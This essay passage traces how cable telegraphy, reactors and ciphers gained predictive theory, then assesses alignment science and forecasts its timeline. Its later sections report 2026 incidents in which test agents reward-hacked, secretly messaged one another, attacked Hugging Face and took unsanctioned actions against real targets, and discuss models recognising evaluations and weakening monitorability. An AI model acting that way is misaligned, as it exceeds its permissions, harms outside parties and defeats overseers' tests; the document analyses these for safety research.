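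Faraday's work and Latimer Clark's tests on a cable to the Netherlands led William Thomson to calculate the delay in 1854, according to the University of Glasgow's *William Thomson, Lord Kelvin 1824-1907* (2008). This was the Thomson who had recently repaired Carnot's theory of engines. He found that a signal spreads along a cable much as heat spreads along an iron bar, so he could reuse equations that Joseph Fourier had written for heat. The delay is proportional to the cable's total resistance times its total capacitance, which is its ability to store charge. Both grow with length:

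delay ∝ (resistance per mile × length) × (capacitance per mile × length) = resistance per mile × capacitance per mile × length²

Doubling a cable's length therefore doubles both its resistance and its capacitance, which makes the delay four times as long. If a signal takes half a second to get through 1,000 miles, it takes two seconds to get through 2,000, and the operator can send only a quarter as many signals a minute. Making the copper and its insulation both twice as thick would cancel the added delay. It cuts the resistance per mile to a quarter and leaves the capacitance per mile unchanged, since that depends on the ratio of the two thicknesses. But each mile then needs four times as much copper, so the cable, being twice as long, needs eight times as much in total.

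A cable from Ireland to Newfoundland had to be six times as long as the one under the Black Sea, which carried at most five words a minute. Thomson warned in 1855 that the longer cable would be 36 times as slow, which comes to one word every seven minutes.

Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, called the law of squares "a fiction of the schools". *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (Hunt, 2020) gives the measurements behind this remark. The last column shows what a strict law of squares would predict from the measurement at the shortest length.

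| Miles of wire | Delay Whitehouse measured | Delay by the law of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.08 seconds | – |
| 498 | 0.79 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 1,020 | 1.42 seconds | 12 seconds |

Thomson replied that the delay an experimenter sees also depends on how he applies the current and how sensitive his receiver is, and that the full theory fitted these results. Whitehouse also claimed that thicker wire increased the delay, but he had sent the current through three separately insulated thin wires at once instead of testing a thick one.

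Thomson conceded one point to Whitehouse, that bad instruments and not the cable had slowed the Black Sea line, which should have managed about 100 words a minute. Dividing that by 36 gives a little under three words a minute for the Atlantic, about the same as Thomson's own revised estimate of 17 letters a minute. Thomson had kept the law and corrected the measurement he started from. Samuel Morse, the telegraph pioneer, had promised ten words a minute, but when Whitehouse tried his equipment on the finished cable in August 1857, before it was laid, it managed 20 words in 16 minutes.

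There was more to the company's choice of a thin cable than ignoring Thomson and listening to Whitehouse. Cyrus Field, the American paper merchant behind the project, had promised to have the cable working by the summer of 1857. Three weeks after the company registered, its board approved a thin cable on the advice of three men, none of them a cable engineer. PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry* calls the design Whitehouse's, but Hunt found from the company's minutes that Whitehouse had asked for thicker insulation. Faraday then wrongly told engineers that a thicker wire would slow the signals because it takes more charge. He forgot that its lower resistance more than makes up for this. Thomson knew Faraday was wrong, but he had joined the company's board and thought a thin cable could still make money.

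He also found that the conductivity of copper wires sold as pure could differ almost twofold. He persuaded the company to test the copper for its last 900 miles of cable, at £42 a mile instead of £40. The other 2,000 miles or so had already been made.

Crews landed the cable on 5 August 1858. Hot sun had softened its insulation in the factory yard, and repeated handling had strained it. Whitehouse then used five-foot induction coils to put thousands of volts through it. Hunt thinks the high voltage probably worsened existing faults, so the usual story that Whitehouse destroyed the cable is only partly right. Whitehouse had no standard resistances to measure with, so he guessed that the fault was in the harbour and had men replace a section there. Thomson's measurements put the fault 200 to 400 miles out, in deep water. The company dismissed Whitehouse on 17 August, and the cable had stopped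 working by early September.

*The maths behind the trans-Atlantic telegraph cable* (2017) puts the cable's speed at about 0.1 words a minute, the rate implied by press reports that Queen Victoria's 99-word greeting took over 16 hours. But Whitehouse's repair crew had interrupted the message, so the cable was faster, though still very slow.

The failure killed nobody but cost investors most of £350,000. A British inquiry blamed inadequate preliminary investigation and asked for standard electrical units. Jenkin's 1862 paper, *Experimental Researches on the Transmission of Electric Signals Through Submarine Cables*, followed up on Thomson's theory with tests of signals through different lengths of one cable. The company ordered a new cable to scientific specifications, with nearly three times as much copper per mile as the failed one. The new cable worked from July 1866.

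Undersea telegraphy had usable predictions in 1855 if Thomson's paper counts by itself, or by 1862 if someone else had to apply it. Counting from 1851, the transition therefore took 4 to 11 years. Routine use began in 1866, eight years after a costly cable whose operators guessed at the voltage.

### Reactors

With reactors, the physics came before the engineering. In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained within weeks that the nucleus was splitting, and other physicists soon showed that each split releases two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

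They needed to predict one number:

k = neutrons in one generation ÷ neutrons in the generation before

The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows above 1. Fermi estimated k from about 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite, none big enough to keep a reaction going. As his team built the full pile, they plotted neutron counts after each layer and forecast which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. They were right to within about one layer out of 57.

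The same physics shows why reactors are controllable. In a water-cooled reactor, most neutrons cause the next split within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all of them did, k = 1.001 would multiply the power by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, every second. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear seconds or even a minute later. As long as the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, power at k = 1.001 rises by only one or two per cent a second. If k goes above about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without them, and power rises too fast to control.

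Reactors entered regular service in 1944 at Hanford, Washington, where they made plutonium for bombs, so the transition time is minus two years. Even so, the first Hanford reactor lost power within hours of starting up, because xenon-135, a product of fission, strongly absorbs neutrons and nobody had allowed for it. As a precaution, engineers from DuPont, a chemical company, had built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists asked for, and filling the extra channels solved the problem.

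Serious accidents followed all the same.

| Accident | Deaths | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Windscale, England, 1957 | none at once; perhaps 100 to 240 later cancers, not all fatal | Graphite had stored energy under bombardment; the core caught fire |
| SL-1, Idaho, 1961 | 3 | An operator pulled one control rod too far by hand |
| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, 1979 | none known | A valve stuck open, and operators cut back the emergency cooling |
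| Chernobyl, Ukraine, 1986 | about 30 within months; perhaps 4,000 later | Operators ran an unstable design outside its limits |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | 1 officially linked to radiation; about 2,300 linked to the evacuation | A tsunami cut the power for cooling |

Fermi's equations predict how many neutrons there will be, but not how graphite will change after years of bombardment or what a tired operator will believe. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the crew wrongly took it to mean that the valve was shut.

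In some of these accidents, people already had the physics they needed. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products are still decaying. A day after shutdown, a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about half a per cent of that, or roughly 15 megawatts, which is enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour. Physicists could calculate this in the 1940s. Soviet engineers learned in 1983 that pushing in all the control rods could briefly raise the power, but the operators who did so at Chernobyl in 1986 did not know this. The crew of HMS *Captain* likewise did not know what specialists had worked out.

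Predicting how a whole plant might fail was a separate problem. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the first serious attempt, a study for the American nuclear regulator published in 1975. His team listed ways in which pumps, valves and people could fail and combined their probabilities. This works well when failures are independent, but one event can cause many at once. If 12 backup generators each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, all 12 would fail together about once in 10²⁴ tries. The Fukushima tsunami knocked out 12 of the site's 13 backup generators in one afternoon.

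Nuclear power stations had been selling electricity since 1956, 19 years before this kind of prediction arrived. Even 19 years is a low estimate, because a review panel concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's stated margins of error were much too narrow.

### Ciphers

Unlike boiler engineers, cipher designers face opponents who look for their mistakes and change methods when the designers change theirs. In the ninth century, the Baghdad scholar al-Kindi described how to break a cipher that replaces each letter with another, by counting the symbols and matching the most common ones to the most common letters of the language. Cipher clerks responded by giving common letters several symbols, and later by switching between alphabets as they wrote.

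Cipher designers had no way to calculate whether their precautions were enough. Mary, Queen of Scots, was executed in 1587 after a code-breaker read letters in which she supported a plot to kill Elizabeth I. German commanders trusted the Enigma machine throughout the Second World War, although Polish mathematicians had first broken it in 1932.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a mathematical account of secrecy in 1949. He called a cipher perfect if intercepting a message leaves the enemy's guesses about its contents unchanged. Suppose a clerk adds a random secret digit, the key, to each digit of his message and sends only the last digit of each sum. If the enemy sees a 7, the original digit was 3 if the key was 4, and 9 if the key was 8. All ten keys are equally likely, so the enemy has learned nothing about the original digit, and a faster computer would not help.

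Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as much random key as message. He also worked out how much text an enemy needs to break a weaker cipher:

letters needed ≈ bits of key ÷ wasted bits per letter

A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or 88 bits. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter because its spelling is predictable, so about 28 letters of ciphertext are enough, in principle, to leave only one sensible solution.

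This is predictive theory in the full sense, but it was impractical for most people because they would have to deliver a fresh key as long as everything they meant to send. The Soviet Union tried, and during the war its printers duplicated some pages of key. American code-breakers used the duplicates to read parts of nearly 3,000 messages.

Online shoppers can't exchange books of random digits with every shop. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have built ciphers that strangers can use, based on mathematical problems that seem to take too long to solve, such as finding the two large primes that someone multiplied together. For many of these ciphers, there is a proof that anyone who can break the cipher quickly can also solve the problem quickly. If the problem takes 2¹¹² steps, and the proof shows that solving it takes at most 2¹⁰ times as much work as breaking the cipher, then breaking the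 cipher takes at least 2¹⁰² steps, far more than any computer can perform.

Nobody has proved that the problem takes 2¹¹² steps. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) points out that essentially no problem has been proved to have the right kind of difficulty. If someone finds a method that needs only 2⁶⁰ steps, the theorem stays true, but the guarantee shrinks to 2⁵⁰ steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in about two weeks.

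Something like this has now happened to ciphers in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, which rest on different mathematics.

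The US National Security Agency was more urgent. Its advisory, reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A cipher therefore has to stay secure for as long as its secrets matter. Engineers can prevent a bridge from collapsing by replacing it in time, but replacing a cipher does not protect messages that adversaries have already copied.

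The harm a mathematical discovery does to cryptography depends on how large the advance is. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, stresses that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break the systems built on it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, that roughly halved its security in bits. Going from 128 bits to 64 divides the attacker's work by 2⁶⁴, but longer keys could restore the security with some loss of efficiency. Four other Anthropic papers, in November, dealt with the mathematics behind the newer standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one described new quantum attacks on the standards, which are still far too slow to be practical, and the other three supported the standards' security.

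Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) takes the same view. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for founding the theory behind such proofs, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption. The rule is sensible, but it is a craftsman's rule, since surviving past attacks is the same kind of evidence as the carpenter's hundred shelves, and that evidence weakens once the attackers improve. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the practical response is to build systems that can swap one algorithm for another.

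The starting date for ciphers is hard to choose. Shannon's theory took 500 years if we count from about 1450, when Italian states began to keep permanent embassies and write to them in cipher, but only 35 if we count from the wireless traffic of 1914. The ciphers that let strangers communicate without first sharing a secret key have been widely used since about 1995, and after more than 30 years they still have no security proof free of unproved assumptions.

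### What the fast cases share

| What people could predict | First use | Sound explanation | Usable prediction | Routine use | Transition time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in a cable | 1851 | 1854–55 | 1855–62 | from 1866 | 4 to 11 years |
| Lift and drag of a wing | 1909 | 1902–18 | 1918 | 1920s | 9 years |
| A chain reaction | 1944 | 1939 | 1942 | 1944 | −2 years |
| Accidents in a nuclear plant | 1956 | piecemeal | 1975 | about 1990 | 19 years |
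| Secrecy with a shared key | about 1450 | 1949 | 1949 | rare | about 500 years |
| Secrecy between strangers | about 1995 | partial, from the 1980s | only on unproved assumptions | – | over 30 years, unfinished |

The three fastest cases shared three advantages. Tests were easy to run, since the Wrights could try a wing in minutes and Fermi's small piles could not start a runaway chain reaction. Everyone agreed on what to measure, whether pounds of lift, seconds of delay or neutrons per generation. Each field could also borrow older theory. Thomson had Fourier's equations, Prandtl had a century and a half of fluid mechanics, and Fermi could treat neutrons much like a gas spreading through a solid.

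Cheap tests and agreed measurements don't explain why some fields developed quickly, because slow fields had them too. Steam engineers measured coal per horsepower-hour, and Smeaton experimented on a small engine. Brewers had thermometers and saccharometers, and a spoiled trial batch cost them pennies. Steam engineering still took 147 years to reach a predictive theory, and brewing took 98. Ciphers show that lacking a measurement does hurt, since a designer can count the attacks that failed but not the ones nobody has thought of yet.

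Borrowed theory separates the fast fields from the slow ones much better. Part of this separation comes from the choice of starting date, though, as it did with ship stability. Leonhard Euler published the basic equations of fluid flow in 1757, and if the count for wings began there, Prandtl's theory would have taken 161 years. The fast technologies also arrived later, when there was more science to borrow and more people trained to use it.

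It is also hard to tell in advance which theory to borrow. Combrune applied the wrong chemistry to his beer, and engine builders drew the wrong lessons from waterwheels. Fluid mechanics looked unpromising for most of its history because Jean d'Alembert had shown in 1752 that a body moving steadily through an ideal fluid meets no resistance. In January 1857, even Faraday, the leading electrical experimenter of the day, would have given an investor the wrong answer about whether thick cables worked better than thin ones.

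A forecaster can see beforehand whether a field has cheap tests and agreed measurements, but those traits alone predict little about how soon it will develop a predictive theory. Having theory it can borrow from another field predicts more, but the forecaster may not recognise the right theory until it has worked. The questions that were answered quickly were also narrow. Physicists could calculate a chain reaction two years before reactors entered service, but a rough method for predicting accidents in a whole plant came 19 years after the first nuclear power station opened. Four years after that, the crew at Three Mile Island misread an indicator light during the accident there.

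## Where alignment science stands by the same four dates

Before AI developers train a language model, they can forecast how accurately it will predict text, but not how often it will deceive its users or break its instructions after release. The two forecasts need separate dates, just as those for an engine's fuel use and its boiler's strength did.

### Choosing a first year

The count could reasonably start anywhere from 1960 to about 2025. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the one they want. A few researchers began working on the problem full time around 2000. Some of their ideas still guide the field, such as the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off. But nobody relied on the machines they were writing about, so their theory came before any first use, like the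 nuclear physics of 1939.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system from human preferences. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair. A second network learns to predict those choices, and training adjusts the system to score well on those predictions. After about 900 choices, a simulated robot could do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. This was only a demonstration, so it doesn't count as first use, though the best argument for dating first use to 2017 is that developers still shape their models with descendants of this method.

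Regular service began in 2022. That January OpenAI made models trained on human preferences the default for its paying customers, and on 30 November it released ChatGPT to the public. One could also date regular service from about 2025, when customers began leaving models to work alone on long tasks, because unnoticed misconduct matters most in such work. But like counting brittle fracture from the first all-welded ships, that choice leaves out years in which people learned much of what they now know.

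Late 2022 fits the definition best, but 2017 is a reasonable alternative if the aim is to measure how long researchers have had the method. By December 2026, the wait has lasted four years counting from late 2022, or nine counting from 2017.

### Predicting a training run

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average, over a large sample of text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent.

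Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computation, usually called compute, on training:

loss = k × compute^(−b)

Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured b at about 0.05 in 2020. For a model that starts with a loss of 2, this gives:

| Compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10 times as much | 1.78 | 17% |
| 100 times as much | 1.59 | 20% |
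| 1 million times as much | 1.00 | 37% |

The formula can't hold for ever, because human writing is partly unpredictable, so later versions add a floor below which the loss cannot fall.

Developers train a series of small models and plot their losses on logarithmic scales. The law is a straight line on this plot, and they extend it to the model they want to build. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It made the forecast shortly after training began, so this is the kind of dated calculation that marks usable prediction.

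Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that within one family of designs the final loss depends only on compute, the amount of data and the size of the network. Nobody knows why the law takes this form or what sets the value of b. Engineers get both constants by fitting a curve to past runs, as Basquin did with data from Wöhler's axles.

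A forecast of the loss also gives no information about a model's intentions. Training on text rewards a model for predicting whatever people wrote, including lies. A model that can predict a swindler's next sentence has a lower loss than one that can't, whether or not it would swindle anyone. Developers then train the model further on human preferences and scored tasks. The forecast doesn't cover this later training, which strongly affects the model's behavior.

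Rare events are also hard to see in an average. If four conversations in a million went badly wrong, even double the usual loss in those conversations would raise the overall loss by only 0.0004 per cent, too little to notice.

### A theory under construction

Simon and his 13 co-authors think a broader theory is on its way. They call it learning mechanics, and they give five lines of evidence for it.

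- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In networks whose layers only multiply and add, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks often learn simple things first too.
- Networks become easier to analyse when theorists imagine them as infinitely wide, much as the gas law comes from imagining an endless number of molecules.
- Simple laws describe some overall measurements, including the loss.
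- Theorists have begun to explain the settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. For example, an engineer can often double both the size of each adjustment and the number of examples behind it, halve the number of steps, and get nearly the same result.
- Networks with different designs often end up with similar internal representations of the same data.

One of the simple laws comes with a good part of its explanation. Training repeatedly moves the network's adjustable numbers downhill towards a lower loss, and the size of each move is the learning rate times the slope. Think of a valley with curvature s. At a distance x from the bottom the slope is s × x, so one step changes the distance like this:

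new distance = (1 − learning rate × s) × x

If the learning rate times the curvature s is more than 2, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands further from it than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when s exceeds 200. In experiments that used all the data for each step, the curvature rose to about this limit and stayed there. Theorists have worked out that training doesn't diverge at that point because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter ground. They have not yet explained why the curvature rises, except in simplified networks.

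This is real progress for a field that Rahimi called alchemy in 2017. But Simon and colleagues concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and that the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were a decade or two ago. They want a mature theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Under "useful" they include rigorous foundations for safety work, and by "humble" they mean that the theory should come with a statement of where it stops working, which Bouguer's formula for small heels lacked.

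Simon and colleagues are making the case for their own field, so their optimism deserves some skepticism. A bigger problem for alignment is that the theory they expect, learning mechanics, would describe coarse aggregate quantities and average cases. Its supporters prefer accurate averages to worst-case guarantees. That is a sensible way to build a physics of learning, but a developer worried about four bad conversations in a million needs to know about the rare cases. Simon and colleagues expect help from researchers who study the mechanisms inside particular trained networks, work they compare to biology.

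### Looking inside

Those researchers, who call their field interpretability, have recently set less ambitious goals. Anthropic's team used to work mainly on breaking a whole network into parts people could understand, then describing how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a network has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate internal activity into text are working better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, although the team doesn't yet trust them as a main line of defence.

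The change also reflects urgency. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out, but Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing it out. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

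*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the translation tools. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description in ordinary English, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to contain information about them. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

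This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods. Like Southern's steam indicator, the tool measures an existing machine but can't predict how the next one will behave.

Some researchers are more hopeful about the larger aim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines individual neurons, the small units inside a network that most of the field had considered too tangled to interpret directly. It finds that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that people can use these descriptions to predict when they will fire. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. If others confirm it, a full account of a network may be closer than Anthropic's change of plan suggests.

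### Tests that a model can recognise

Without a theory, developers rely on trials, which are getting harder to interpret. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some of them reason about how to respond. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would look safer than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

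If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misconduct is below about 3 in 1,000. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the tester can claim only that the rate is below about 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent. To show that misconduct is rarer than five in a million, she would need 600,000 trials with no misconduct and no suspicion. At AISI's figure, she would have to run 15 million trials to get them.

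This is a worst case, because it assumes that a trial is worthless whenever the model suspects a test. A model may suspect a test but then conclude that it probably isn't in one, or behave the same way regardless. It may also suspect a test during real work. Nobody can yet say how much to discount the results. De Havilland had a similar problem with the Comet, whose test cabin was tougher than the cabins in service.

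Monitoring models as they work, the obvious alternative, is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

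### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

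The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack probably went beyond their instructions, and then carried on. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because they had misunderstood the scoring.

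OpenAI reviewed the records and found four patterns behind the episode. The agents cheated to get a better score, kept going when a task looked hopeless, talked to each other without permission and adopted other agents' goals. Researchers have known about this kind of cheating, which they call reward hacking, for a decade. In a well-known early example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. So developers could explain this kind of failure, but they could not predict that a particular model, given particular tasks, would attack another company.

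Earlier signs came in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what those signs meant. As with *Captain*'s curve of stability, one part of an organisation had the information while people elsewhere made decisions without it.

Even the investigation had to rely on AI whose behaviour people could not fully predict. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Its data was also missing a small part of the activity under investigation.

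AISI had an accident of its own later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it was testing models' hacking skills with some safety filters off and had deliberately given them internet access. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July and records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that these occurred in 10 of the attempts, with 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

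Ten in 122 is about 8 per cent, though allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 4 and 15 per cent. The figure is useful for those two challenges, but nobody knows how to convert it into a rate for a different task.

AISI later replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. In this case, at least, the model's answers about right and wrong were a poor guide to its conduct. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much they improved.

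Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that on 30 July the company disclosed three more cases of Claude models getting into real computer systems, a count it later raised to four. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts, found those four again but nothing else as serious. Anthropic explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than AISI's, since a model that believed its instructions would have thought it was attacking a mock target.

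The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents at the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. British law has required boiler owners to report explosions since 1882.

None of the July incidents is known to have killed or injured anybody, but they did cost money. OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. OpenAI has not published the cost, but the incidents probably meet the condition that a technology's failures must have done serious damage.

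### Becoming a science, or not yet testable?

There is good evidence that alignment is turning into a science. Developers can forecast a model's loss before training it, theorists have explained several features of training, and Anthropic can detect some of a model's thoughts that do not appear in its output. Within weeks of the July accidents, investigators produced detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. The Versailles railway disaster of 1842 also led to research on axles, but nearly two decades passed before Wöhler published his tests.

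The opposite view is that the field can't yet test its most important claims. A developer who believes a new training method has made a model more honest has to test this, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. If it passes, the developer can't tell whether it is honest or was only being careful during the test. On this view, the newer tools measure behaviour and internal activity, but no theory connects either to how a model will behave in a new setting.

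Alignment researchers can test claims about how a model behaves in situations they can stage, so "not yet testable" goes too far. AISI's replays were an ordinary experiment that changed one condition at a time and counted the results. They refuted the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary. The sceptics are right about prediction, because researchers, like the carpenter with his hundred shelves, can't calculate what a model will do outside those situations.

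Training and conduct therefore get different dates. A reasonable starting date for training is about 2012, when neural networks began handling speech recognition on ordinary phones.

| What a developer could predict | First use | Sound explanation | Usable prediction | Routine use | Transition time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's loss | about 2012 | partial | 2020–23 | early 2020s, at leading companies | 8 to 11 years |
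| A model's conduct in untested conditions | 2022, or 2017 | fragments, such as reward hacking | – | – | over 4 years, or over 9, unfinished |

Conduct is a censored case, like the ciphers that strangers use. Routine use looks even further off. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work out good practice with developers, which might later inform formal standards.

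The count of years for conduct will stop when developers can forecast misconduct in untested conditions and other people's tallies of misconduct match the forecasts. One correct forecast could be luck, so developers will need a method that works repeatedly. Fermi's team could predict which layer of the pile would start the chain reaction because they had a method that worked on every pile they built.

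## From durations to a forecast

Alignment does not yet have a usable predictive theory, but the past cases give a first guess at how long one might take. The calculations use a single number for each case, so "years used" is a middle value wherever the evidence supports more than one end date. The last column gives the shortest and longest durations that a reasonable choice of dates allows.

| What people wanted to predict | First use | Usable prediction | Years used | Range |
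|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a ship will capsize | about 1500 | 1798–1868 | 335 | 0 to 370 |
| A steam engine's fuel use | 1712 | 1859 | 147 | 84 to 147 |
| The strength of a boiler | about 1800 | 1852–60 | 56 | 52 to 60 |
| The hardness of quenched steel | about 1860 | 1942 | 82 | 40 to 82 |
| The growth of a crack in metal | 1830 | 1957–63 | 130 | 17 to 133 |
| How a batch of beer will ferment | about 1785 | 1883 | 98 | 98 |
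| How long to heat a tin of food | 1810 | 1920–23 | 112 | 110 to 113 |
| Delay in an undersea cable | 1851 | 1855–62 | 7.5 | 4 to 11 |
| Lift and drag of a wing | 1909 | 1918 | 9 | 9 to 15 |
| A nuclear chain reaction | 1944 | 1942 | −2 | −2 |
| Accidents in a nuclear plant | 1956 | 1975 | 19 | 19 or more |
| Secrecy with a shared key | about 1450 | 1949 | 500 | 35 to 500 |
| Secrecy between strangers | about 1995 | – | over 31, unfinished | – |
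| A model's conduct in untested conditions | 2017 or 2022 | – | over 9 or over 4, unfinished | – |

Most of the wide ranges come from different choices of what counts as first use. The figure of zero years for ships, for example, counts from low-sided turret ships like *Captain*. The twelve finished cases have a median of 90 years, the midpoint between steel and beer. Forecasts of a language model's training loss, which took 8 to 11 years, are excluded because they concern the same machines as alignment and so can't serve as outside evidence.

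Counted from 2017, alignment will be ten years old in 2027, so ten is a convenient age to use. The question is then how likely a field that still has no predictive theory after ten years is to get one in the next ten or twenty.

### Counting

A forecast for a field that has already gone ten years without a predictive theory uses only the cases that took longer than that. This excludes the chain reaction, the cable and the wing, which people could predict sooner. The forecast is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has already happened. Similarly, a 70-year-old can expect to die at a later age than a newborn can, because the estimate excludes people who died younger.

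chance of ending in the next ten years = cases that ended between years 10 and 20 ÷ cases that lasted beyond year 10

Ten past cases lasted beyond their tenth year. Only one of them, accidents in nuclear plants, ended by its twentieth, so the chance of ending within the next ten years is 1 in 10. The chance over the next twenty years is also 1 in 10, because no other case ended by its thirtieth.

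The ciphers that strangers use belong in this count even though their wait isn't over. Their wait has already lasted 31 years, so we know it did not end in either period.

Small changes in the dates change the forecast a lot. If we use the longest waits in the table for wings (15 years) and cables (11 years), three of the twelve cases ended between years 10 and 20, which raises the chance to 25 per cent.

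### Fitting a curve

Counting ignores how much longer than thirty years the slow cases took. A lognormal curve uses all the durations. It assumes that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a wait of more than twice the median is as likely as a wait of less than half the median. That suits durations better than an ordinary bell curve, which would allow negative waits and make very long ones almost impossible.

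The fit uses the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the durations for the eleven finished cases with a positive duration. The mean is 4.25, which corresponds to a median of about 70 years, and the standard deviation is 1.36, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.9. Roughly two-thirds of fields should therefore take between 18 and 274 years, and seven of the eleven did.

Let S(x) be the share of fields that take longer than x years. Then:

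S(x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − 4.25) ÷ 1.36)

chance of ending in the next t years, after a years of waiting = 1 − S(a + t) ÷ S(a)

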